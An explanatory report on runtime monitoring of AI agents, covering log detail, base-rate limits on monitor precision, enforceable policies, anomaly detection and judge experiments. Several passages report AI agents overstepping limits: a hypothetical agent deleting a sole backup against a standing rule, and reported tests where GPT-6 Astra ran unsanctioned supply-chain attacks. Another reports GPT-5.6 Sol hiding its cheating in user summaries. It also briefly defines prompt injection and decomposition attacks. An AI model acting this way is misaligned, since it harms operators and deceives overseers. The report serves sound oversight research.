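# Runtime monitoring of AI agents and the difficulty of recognising harm

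## What a runtime monitor sees and what it looks for

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching what an agent reads, writes and does while it works, or reading its logs soon afterwards, to notice harm. An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. It might book a trip, repair a program or tidy up a server. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one execution of one task, from the first instruction to the last action. A log is the stored record of a run. The monitor, which can be a fixed rule, a small program, a second language model or a person, reads the run or the log and decides whether to flag it.

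Developers also test agents before release, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that these tests do not account for what users and operators do to a system later, when they train it further or connect it to new tools. Behaviour also varies without such changes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same request expands into a different set of actions on each run, so nobody can list and approve an agent's actions in advance.

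### The agent loop

Most agents share a design that *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that carries text between the two. For example, an administrator might tell an agent that a server's disk is 96 percent full and ask it to free at least 40 gigabytes. The control loop combines this request with the operator's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command. Here the command lists the folders on the disk by size. The framework runs it, and the control loop adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next step.

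In the second round, the model requests details of a 62-gigabyte folder named "old_exports", and the result shows that nothing in it has changed for seven months. In the third, the model requests the folder's deletion. The framework deletes it, and with it the only backup of the company's customer database. After a final check of the free space, the agent reports success.

A monitor can read this loop at several points: the model's input, its reasoning, the tool call, the result, and the effects on the machine. It can still prevent the deletion if it intervenes before the tool call runs, but after that it can only report that the folder is gone.

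A single tool call can have hundreds of effects on the machine. An operating system can record every program that starts, every file that a program opens or deletes, and every network connection. Logs from the agent's framework show that the agent ran a script, but not what the script then did. But Zheng and colleagues observe that a tool which watches only system events cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

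Their own system tries to join the two views. It links a system event to a model's response if the event comes from a program the agent started, if it follows the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a file name or command in the response also appears in the event. Bao and colleagues object that these links break when the effect comes late. Suppose the agent had written a nightly clean-up job instead of deleting the folder at once. The server's scheduler would start the job hours after the agent had finished, and the deletion would look like an isolated event. They propose labelling each file the agent writes to identify the exchange with the model that led to it, and passing the label on to any program that later opens the file. The approach is plausible, but the evidence for it is two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or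 go missing.

### Who sees which part

Few of the parties around an agent see the whole loop. Chan and colleagues distinguish them by role. The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users, so it has access to all inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to collect or keep them. A tool provider, such as a flight-booking site, sees only the requests that reach its own service. A compute provider supplies the hardware and can notice heavy use by a customer, which might indicate a large deployment of agents. The user writes the instructions and sees the answer, along with any intermediate steps the interface shows.

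In the disk-space run, the deployer can have the exact command and the reasoning behind it. The hosting company can see a sudden increase in free disk space. The administrator's colleagues know that no other copy of the database existed, but they have no access to the log and no reason to ask for it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) treats this kind of split as information asymmetry, an old problem in economics and law in which a person who delegates work cannot fully observe how someone else does it. He doubts that the usual remedy of closer monitoring will work unchanged for agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and are made at great speed and scale.

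Users can also run downloadable models on their own machines, where there is no deployer to monitor them. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers and tool providers could fill part of the gap. Banks, for instance, could refuse requests from agents without identification. They also warn that a handful of compute companies could then monitor much of society.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

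Chan and colleagues assess three measures that give outsiders some view of what agents do. One is the agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that shows other parties that an AI agent is involved, and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. The deployer can attach further information, such as the agent's permissions, its goal and the people responsible for it. An identifier detects nothing by itself, but a bank that notices a fraudulent transfer can use it to tell whose agent made the transfer, and an investigator can use it to connect actions in different places to one agent. Common practice is more limited so far. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft industry standard for software records, includes fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, but these go into the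 operator's own records, which the website or bank dealing with the agent does not see.

Real-time monitoring means analysing the agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer or a tool provider can step in. It does not require a stored log, because the monitor can classify each action and then discard the text. This suits business customers who do not want a provider to hold their confidential material.

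The drawback is that the monitor has to judge at once, on the evidence so far. Clear rules work well under that constraint because a program can instantly check whether an agent has called a forbidden tool, passed a spending limit or put a card number into an outgoing message. It could also have stopped the deletion of "old_exports" if someone had listed that folder as protected. For large actions that are not plainly wrong, Chan and colleagues propose a pause until the user confirms, as banks do when they suspend an account over an odd payment.

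Some harm cannot be recognised from any single action. Chan and colleagues imagine a company using an agent to find and hire staff over the long term. The agent screens applications, holds interviews, makes the decisions and later analyses how the new employees perform. If it is biased, each rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern may come to light only after years or across many companies. Finding it requires activity logs, the third measure, kept for long enough to show the pattern. The logs may have to outlast the agent, and an investigator may have to combine them with its successor's. Logs also improve real-time monitoring, since an analyst who finds a new kind of failure in them can write a rule for it.

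A monitor can also review a run shortly after it ends, an approach between judging actions instantly and searching years of records. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which one of OpenAI's models reads the tool use and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents after a session ends. Suspicious cases go to human reviewers. Access to the complete run allows a better-informed verdict, but the review comes too late to prevent harm during the run, such as the deletion of a folder.

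### What monitors look for

Monitors differ in their detection goals, that is, in the kind of event they are meant to find. Each goal calls for its own evidence:

- Broken rules. The agent does something that the operator has explicitly forbidden. A monitor needs the rule in a form that it can check, and the action with its details.
- Misuse. The person directing the agent intends harm, such as fraud. The single steps may look ordinary, so a monitor needs the user's requests, often over several runs, and ideally some knowledge of who the user is.
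- Overreach. The agent pursues a legitimate task but goes beyond what its user or operator authorised. A monitor needs the action and a record of the authorisation: instructions, permissions, approvals.
- Malfunction. The agent gets stuck, misreads a result or reports work that it has not done. A monitor needs error messages, repeated calls and costs, and a way to compare the agent's report with the actual state of things.
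- Data leakage. Confidential material reaches someone who should not have it. A monitor needs the content of what goes out, its origin and its destination.
- Harm that appears only across many agents. Several pricing agents keep prices high together, or thousands of agents overload a service with requests that would be harmless from one. A monitor needs records from all of them, identifiers to keep them apart, and a collective indicator such as prices that move in step.
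- Slow harm. The damage builds up over months, as with the hiring agent. A monitor needs old logs and a record of the eventual outcomes.

Some signs of malfunction are easy to check for. The CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, has published an account by engineers who had run agents in production for months. They flag sessions that make identical tool calls in a row or cost several times the agent's recent average, and people review only those sessions. The engineers found that a sudden jump in cost almost always meant a bug. These checks would not have caught the disk-space run, which consisted of four different commands that all succeeded and cost little.

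That run shows another problem with the list, because the same command could be classified in four ways depending on the circumstances. If the standing instructions told the agent to ask before deleting backups, the deletion was overreach, at least if the agent had grounds to suspect that the folder held backups. If the agent simply misread the folder's contents, it was a malfunction. It would be misuse if an administrator wanted the data gone and disguised the order as housekeeping, and ordinary maintenance if there was a second copy in another building.

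Whether an agent has overstepped depends on what the user intended and permitted, and people rarely write either down in full. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, whether it may hand work to other agents, or when it should come back for consent. A monitor has to fill in those limits before it can detect overreach.

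Records of approval help somewhat. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the log can show whether a person accepted each tool call or a setting let it through. The label "config" covers a company policy, a user's own rule and a tool that Claude Code treats as inherently safe, and the entry does not show which applied. The log also cannot show whether the person who approved a call knew what was in the folder it affected.

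### Six levels of detail

How much a monitor can find depends on how much the log records. The table shows what the log of the disk-space run would contain at six levels of detail, from a bare summary to operating system events.

| Level of detail | What the log contains | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Removed old files and freed 62 GB. The disk is now 65 percent full." | The task succeeded. |
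| Tool names | Four shell commands, all successful, with their durations | The agent ran commands; their content is unknown. |
| Tool arguments and results | The list of folders with sizes and dates, the command that deleted "old_exports", the free space afterwards | The agent deleted one large, old folder; its contents are unknown. |
| Full inputs and outputs | All of that, with the administrator's request and the standing instruction "Ask before deleting backups" | A rule on backups existed; whether it covered this folder is open. |
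| Chain of thought | "This might be a backup, but nothing has changed in seven months, so it is probably safe to remove." | The model's text raised the possibility, and the agent went ahead without asking. |
| Operating-system events | A program that the agent's shell started removed 310 files, among them "customers_full.dump" | The folder held copies of a database. |

The first five rows add detail to a single view from inside the agent's own software. The last row is a view from outside, and it is weak evidence on its own because a legitimate clean-up could also involve 310 deletions. The file names, combined with the standing instruction and the reasoning, are strong evidence that something went wrong. But no row shows that there was no other copy of the files, which is what made the mistake a disaster. A monitor could get this information only from a source outside the run, such as an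 inventory of the company's backups.

Logs often contain only the information near the top of the table. When an organisation turns on log export in Claude Code, the logs by default record each tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and out. Prompts, arguments and tool results each require a further setting, and even then Claude Code shortens long arguments. An organisation can also record complete requests and responses, except for the model's extended thinking, which the software removes. According to Anthropic, sessions in Cowork, another of its agent products, export only metadata if they start on the web or in the mobile app. The OpenTelemetry draft also makes instructions and message content optional. There are good reasons for these defaults, including privacy, but a monitor that relies on the resulting logs has only the information in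 the table's second row.

### How to measure a monitor

Three terms describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful, which matters most to a reviewer with a queue of alerts. A fourth term, the base rate, is the share of all runs that are harmful, and it depends on the agents and their users, not on the monitor.

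The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, while precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. When harm is rare, a monitor can have a very low false-positive rate and still have poor precision.

All four terms apply only after somebody has sorted the runs into harmful and harmless. A person who judges the disk-space run by its summary, or by the names of its tools, will label it harmless, and a monitor that let it pass will then count as correct.

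## What logic and probability say about detecting rare harm

### Runs that leave the same log

A monitor can judge a run only from what it reads. If a harmful run and a harmless run leave identical logs, a monitor reading those logs cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. A language model may give different answers to the same log, but it will still flag both runs with the same probability.

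Suppose that agents clean up a disk in 100 runs, each time by deleting one large folder, and that in four of these runs the folder held the only copy of something important. A log of tool names is identical for every run, showing four successful shell commands. Whether the monitor flags all the runs or a random half of them, about 4 percent of the flagged runs will be harmful, which is the base rate. If the log also contains the arguments, the monitor can read the folders' names. Say that ten names suggest a backup or a database, and that three of the four harmful runs are among those ten. Flagging those ten gives a recall of 75 percent and a precision of 30 percent. The monitor misses the fourth harmful run because its folder was called "temp2", which doesn't suggest a backup or a database.

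The total variation distance measures how much the logs of harmful runs differ from those of harmless runs, based on how often each possible log occurs in each group. It equals the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate that any monitor can achieve using those logs. In the example, the gap is zero for tool names. For folder names it is about 68 percentage points, since the monitor flags 75 percent of the harmful runs and 7 of the 96 harmless ones.

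More detail can never reduce this gap. One log is coarser than another if a program could produce it from the other, for example by stripping the arguments from a fuller log to leave a list of tool names. Any monitor designed for the coarse log also works on the fine one, because it can strip the extra detail first. The fine log therefore allows every combination of recall and false-positive rate that the coarse log does, and may allow better ones. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

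The theorem ranks two logs only if one can be computed from the other. Neither the log of an agent's framework nor the operating system's record of events can be computed from the other, since each contains information that the other lacks. The theorem is therefore no help in choosing between them if a company can keep only one. It implies only that having both is at least as good as having either alone.

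The theorem also concerns the best possible monitor, which ignores everything irrelevant. A real monitor may overlook the decisive line in a long log or mistake a harmless line for a suspicious one, so it may do worse with more text. Model judges also add some randomness. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, had a model judge score the same recorded runs three times. The success rate it assigned differed between passes by up to 1.9 percentage points for one agent and 1.5 points for another. These differences in the totals are small, but the judge could have reversed its verdict on many individual runs if the reversals mostly cancelled out.

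### What a monitor can establish before the run ends

A real-time monitor also lacks information about the rest of the run. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program as it runs, use only the steps taken so far, and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run passes or fails regardless of other runs, no continuation can repair a violation, and every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, a technical term for requirements that some particular bad thing never happens.

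Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor stops the program at the first attempt to send a message. An operator could apply the same rule to an agent that handles confidential documents. As Schneider points out, though, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its definition of "send" covers them all. Writing such a definition is difficult for an agent with access to a command line, which has a great many ways to send messages.

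Rules that require something to happen are harder to monitor. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must deliver a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller may do nothing. The delivery could always still come, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Similarly, an agent instructed to tell the administrator about every deletion has not yet broken the rule if it has deleted a folder but not reported it.

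If the agent has to report within ten steps, however, the monitor can establish a violation when the tenth step passes without a report. A monitor that reads logs after a run has a built-in deadline, because the agent can take no further steps. Later review has this advantage in addition to fuller context.

A monitor can detect a missed deadline that it could not have prevented. Schneider notes that a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce a limit in seconds on how long a user waits for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops. It can enforce a limit in program steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined his account by separating the actions that a monitor can stop from those that it can only observe. When an agent books trips or trades goods, its monitor can only observe much of what matters, such as a price change or a message from another company's agent.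 A monitor that can do more than stop the program can enforce more. For example, it could withhold the customer's payment until the seller delivers.

Schneider's first condition, that each run passes or fails on its own, excludes some of the most important harms. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether its output would have been different if the secret had been different, so detecting a leak means comparing several possible runs. Bias in the hiring agent from the previous section also depends on what the agent would have done with an equally qualified applicant of another background, and a monitor that reads only one run can't make that comparison.

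The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents the harm along with some harmless behaviour. The ban on messages after reading a file is such a rule, since most of the messages it stops would have leaked nothing. Schneider mentions the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs and so prevents every violation. A monitor can therefore raise false alarms even when it applies its rule without error.

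### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

There is seldom an exact rule for identifying misuse or overreach. Monitors miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how rare the harm is.

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Among *N* runs, *b* × *N* are harmful, and the monitor flags a share *r* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*) × *N* runs are harmless, and the monitor flags a share *f* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

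precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a provider's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, are harmful. A monitor with a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would be excellent by most standards. It would flag 95 of the harmful runs, but also about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Of roughly 10,095 flags, only 95 would be correct, a precision of about 0.9 percent.

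Even if the monitor flagged all 100 harmful runs, precision would still be only 1 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise precision to almost 9 percent. The table gives the precision of a monitor with 95 percent recall at several base rates and false-positive rates.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
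| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

Precision is close to one half when the false-positive rate about equals the base rate. If harm occurs once in 100,000 runs, a monitor can therefore flag no more than one harmless run in 100,000 if about half of its alarms are to be correct. Precision on a test set can mislead because it depends on how common harm is in that set. If a developer tests the monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent gives a precision of 99.9 percent. The same monitor has a precision of 0.9 percent in the provider's traffic, where harm is much rarer.

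Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions (two intrusions, each affecting ten entries). Even a detector that misses nothing then needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are correct. Lowering recall to 70 percent matters much less. At the 1 in 100,000 rate, 58 percent of alarms are still correct. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

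He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and nobody has a firm figure for agents either. Precision would be much less of a problem for a provider whose agents cause harm once in 100 runs.

A flag is informative even when precision is low. In the example with 10 million runs, a flag raises the probability of harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106. The absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 2 million, because only 5 of the almost 10 million unflagged runs are harmful.

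### Checking every action

These figures assume one verdict per run. A real-time monitor gives a verdict on every action, and an agent may take hundreds. Suppose a harmless run has 200 actions and the monitor wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 percent. The monitor raises at least one false alarm in the other 18 percent or so of harmless runs, which is about 1.8 million out of 10 million.

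In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. If an odd but legitimate command sets off the monitor and the agent repeats it 30 times, all 30 false alarms fall on a single run. Depending on how the errors cluster, the share of harmless runs with a false alarm can be anywhere from 0.1 percent to 20 percent. To guarantee that this share stays below 0.1 percent however the errors cluster, an operator needs a monitor that wrongly flags no more than one harmless action in 200,000.

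Axelsson says it is an open problem how much data a detector must examine before it can be said to have missed an intrusion. He treated ten log entries as one event for convenience, but the choice of unit can change the base rate drastically. At his imaginary site, every day contains an intrusion, so a detector that judged whole days would face a base rate of 100 percent, and its alarms would always be correct but useless. Published false-positive rates for agent monitors are comparable only if they refer to the same unit, whether that is an action, a run or a customer.

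### Why the same instruction produces different runs

An agent given the same instruction ten times may behave well nine times and badly once. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several sources of randomness in tests of agents: the sampling inside the language model, the behaviour of outside services, and the way the test scores the result.

Language models produce text by sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the likeliest token, but runs can still differ. Computers round numbers at each step of a long sum, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which may change with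 the number of other requests the hardware is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one is chosen. The environment can also vary, since a website may have changed or a search may return different results. An agent reads its own earlier output at every step, so one different word near the start can lead it to a different file and then to a different plan.

Random variation between runs has a moderate effect on test scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from six systems, each pairing one of three models with one of two frameworks. Success rates estimated from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted at temperature zero.

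*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined what varies from run to run, using 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, but the arguments, such as file names or search terms, differed. Agents that varied in their choice or order of tools tended to succeed less often. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success, and the paper calls it benign.

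That conclusion does not apply to harm. In the disk-space run, the choice of tools was unremarkable, and whether the run did harm depended on one argument, the name of the folder. An agent that deletes "old_exports" in one run and a folder of temporary files in the next uses the same tools in the same order and frees enough space both times. A log of tool names omits the arguments, which vary most between runs.

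### How often a failure has to occur before a test shows it

An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, illustrates how intermittent a serious failure can be. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of an OpenAI model. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and observed whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack reached a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

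According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on a real task. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Astra would attack real targets.

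A short test can easily miss a failure. If each run of GPT-5.6 Sol carries an independent 6.3 percent chance of an attack, a developer who runs it ten times has a 52 percent chance of seeing no attack (0.937 to the tenth power). The developer would need 47 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At Astra's rate, nine runs would be enough.

GPT-5.5's zero is compatible with a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a *p* of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A system with a true rate above 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result. After 100 clean runs, a failure rate of 3 percent remains plausible, and after 300 clean runs, a rate of 1 percent does.

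Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5's result came from a smaller set of tests. If there were fewer than about 48 runs, finding no failures would not rule out the 6.3 percent rate found for its successor. To rule out harm at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, and each would have to resemble real use. The bound also assumes that every failure would be noticed. If the monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

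An average failure rate can hide which models or tasks the failures come from. AISI found that agents had reached real targets in one exercise, taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8 percent of the runs, but 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, so the average describes none of the models well. Failures can also be concentrated in a few tasks. A failure rate of 6 percent might mean that every task fails 6 percent of the time, or that 6 percent of tasks fail every time. Repeating a task will eventually expose the first kind of failure, but finding the second requires testing a wider range of tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes separating these cases by reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is near one if each task always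 gives the same result, and near zero if success is equally uncertain on every task.

### What a sample of logs can miss

The same calculation applies when providers keep only some of their logs. A random sample costs little and provides a good deal of information about common behaviour, but it is much less useful for rare events.

Suppose a provider keeps 5 percent of its runs, chosen at random, and ten runs in the period were harmful. The chance that it discards all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60 percent, so it keeps at least one about 40 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure of keeping at least one, it would have to keep 26 percent of all runs.

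Patterns that span several runs are even harder to detect. If an agent collects account numbers in one run and sends them out in another, an investigator needs both logs to see the connection. The probability that the provider keeps both is 5 percent times 5 percent, or 1 in 400. For a pattern that spans three runs, it is 1 in 8,000.

The provider can improve these odds without storing more by sampling customers instead of runs. If it keeps every run for a random 5 percent of customers, it preserves a two-run pattern within one customer's account 5 percent of the time, twenty times as often as when it samples runs. However, if all ten harmful runs came from one customer, its chance of keeping any of them would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent, although if it kept one it would keep all ten.

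Another approach is to keep every run that a monitor flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample may find little harm, but it is the only way to estimate how much the monitor misses. For the riskiest systems, a provider may monitor every run instead of sampling. OpenAI lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the chain of thought, among its measures for the internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

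### Why unusual behaviour is a poor sign of harm

Many monitors look for patterns already known to be bad. According to Help Net Security, AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable when testing Astra, but it also considers detecting failures not seen in earlier models an urgent, unsolved problem. An obvious idea is to learn what normal runs look like and flag whatever deviates from them.

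Security engineers have long used this method, which they call anomaly detection. Axelsson saw its appeal, since it could find new kinds of attack and abuses of legitimate access that no written rule covers. Detectors that relied on known patterns did much worse on new attacks. But the anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times what his hypothetical site could have tolerated.

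Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded in many fields but was little used in practice to detect network intrusions. Learning systems are good at recognising things similar to their training examples. A spam filter learns from large numbers of both wanted and unwanted messages, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works poorly when normal traffic is diverse, and Sommer and Paxson stress that it is. The volume of data and the mix of programs in use can swing widely within hours for innocent reasons. They also describe a "semantic gap". A detector can show that a computer's traffic differs from its usual profile, but not whether this is an attack, which is what the person on duty needs to know.

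Their argument concerns computer networks, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to agents. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved the same simulated break-in in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Duration and cost therefore differed about threefold between these runs, even though the model, task and outcome were the same. They must vary far more across different tasks and users.

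Rarity makes this worse. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of harmless runs and half of harmful runs as unusual. Among 10 million runs with 100 harmful ones, it flags about 100,000 harmless runs and 50 harmful ones, so about one flag in 2,000 is correct. It misses the other 50 harmful runs because they look normal. The disk-space run would probably be among them, since agents normally delete old files when asked to free disk space.

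Sommer and Paxson recommended giving learning systems for security a narrow target, with a clear idea of which attack the system should find and why its traces would stand out. For agents, this favours a monitor for a specific harm, such as unapproved deletions, over one for strange behaviour in general.

### Living with false alarms

In practice, a flag usually leads to further checks, which the precision calculation leaves out. A provider can pass flagged runs to a second, more careful monitor. Suppose that, of the 10,095 flagged runs in the earlier example, this monitor confirms 90 percent of the harmful ones and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 harmful and 100 harmless runs, a precision of 46 percent and a manageable number for human reviewers. Overall recall falls from 95 to about 86 percent, because the second monitor rejects some harmful runs and cannot recover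 those the first one missed. The improvement also depends on the two monitors making different errors. If both are language models that wrongly flag the same legitimate commands, most of the 10,000 false alarms will remain.

Another option is to wait for further evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem, in which acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. A further signal can be very informative. If 1 user in 100,000 is malicious in every run, and the monitor has the same error rates as before, the probability that a user is malicious is 0.9 percent after one flagged run and 90 percent after two flagged runs out of two, provided that the errors are independent. Often they will not be, since a security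 researcher's legitimate work may set off the monitor every day. Waiting also cannot prevent a harm that happens only once, such as the deletion of a company's only backup.

Reviewers can rank flags by expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Ranking by probability alone would put a 60 percent chance that an agent is stuck in a loop and will waste $200 ahead of a 0.5 percent chance that an agent is destroying data worth $10 million, even though the expected loss is $120 in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

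If a review costs *c* and prevents a loss *L* whenever the run is harmful, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *c*/*L*. At $20 per review and $1 million per harmful run, that threshold is 1 in 50,000. Only 1 in 100,000 runs is harmful, so reviewing every run would cost more than it saved. Reviewing only the flagged runs would be worthwhile even at a precision of 0.9 percent, because the 10,095 reviews would cost about $200,000 and could prevent losses of $95 million. If the typical loss were $1,000, those reviews would cost about twice as much as they saved.

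This is the best answer to the base-rate problem, but it depends on the probability and severity of disasters that have not happened yet, which nobody knows. Many harms are beyond repair by the time a reviewer examines the flag. The answer also assumes that people read the ten-thousandth flag as carefully as the first. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

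## Experiments on what each kind of record adds

In theory, extra detail in a log never makes the best possible monitor worse. Researchers can test how it affects actual monitors by keeping a set of runs fixed and varying only what the monitor reads. The agent's behaviour stays the same, so any change in recall or false alarms comes from the record and how the monitor uses it.

### The final answer

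One way to check an agent with little compute is to give a model judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how well such a judge finds faults, using a simulated customer-support desk. The agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the order was eligible before it paid a refund or passed the case on. The agent was a fixed script that always followed this procedure. Mohammadi made each faulty run by introducing a single fault into a correct run and replaying it, so every faulty run had a matching clean run. The set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, and nobody had to label them by hand.

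Four of the six fault types, including paying a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. The request and reply are therefore identical for a faulty run and its clean twin, so a judge that reads only these cannot distinguish the two. One such judge, with 14 billion parameters, flagged 34 to 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean twins just as often. In all 151 pairs available for comparison, it gave both runs the same verdict and explanation. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall was 20 to 26 percent, and the judge still could not distinguish the runs.

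Measured by recall alone, the judge would therefore have appeared to detect faults that it had no means of seeing. Mohammadi corrects for this by subtracting the share of clean twins that a judge flags from the share of faults that it flags. This difference, which he calls paired discrimination, is 0 for a judge that cannot tell the runs apart and 1 for a perfect one. Over all six fault types, the judge had a recall of 61 percent and a false-positive rate of 33 percent, but a paired discrimination of only 0.16, all of which came from the two fault types that changed the reply.

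The final reply is also the agent's own account of its work, and can be misleading. According to Forkast, a trade news site, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted cheating in its summaries for users, but described the same behaviour as cheating in its chain of thought.

### Tool calls and results

Mohammadi also gave the 14-billion-parameter model every step of each run, including the tool calls and their results, and told it to check the steps one by one. Recall rose to 86 percent, and the model flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It caught every fault of the four types that left the reply unchanged.

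Since the judge's instructions had changed along with the record, Mohammadi also tested a judge that read every step but was told to assess only the reply. Its paired discrimination on those four fault types was 0.69, compared with 0 for the judge that read only the reply and 1 for the judge that checked each step. Access to the steps therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the instruction to check each one accounted for the rest.

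With only 100 clean runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. Mohammadi calculates that with this false-positive rate, precision would be 55 percent if 5 percent of runs were faulty. The test may also have been easier than real monitoring. When the scripted agent refunded the wrong amount, its reply still stated the right one, which gave the judge a contradiction to notice. A real agent that Mohammadi tested stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

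The judge that checked each step also missed most cases of one fault type, in which the final reply contained an invented promise to the customer. It caught only 18 percent of these cases. Of the four invented promises, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. To catch them, the judge had to compare the reply with what the agent had learned from its tools. The record contained both, so more detail would not have solved this problem.

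These support cases were short, but in longer runs a monitor may have to connect events that are far apart. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) examined this with about 6,200 synthetic runs and two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless on their own. In a prompt injection, an outsider places an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it as if it came from the user.

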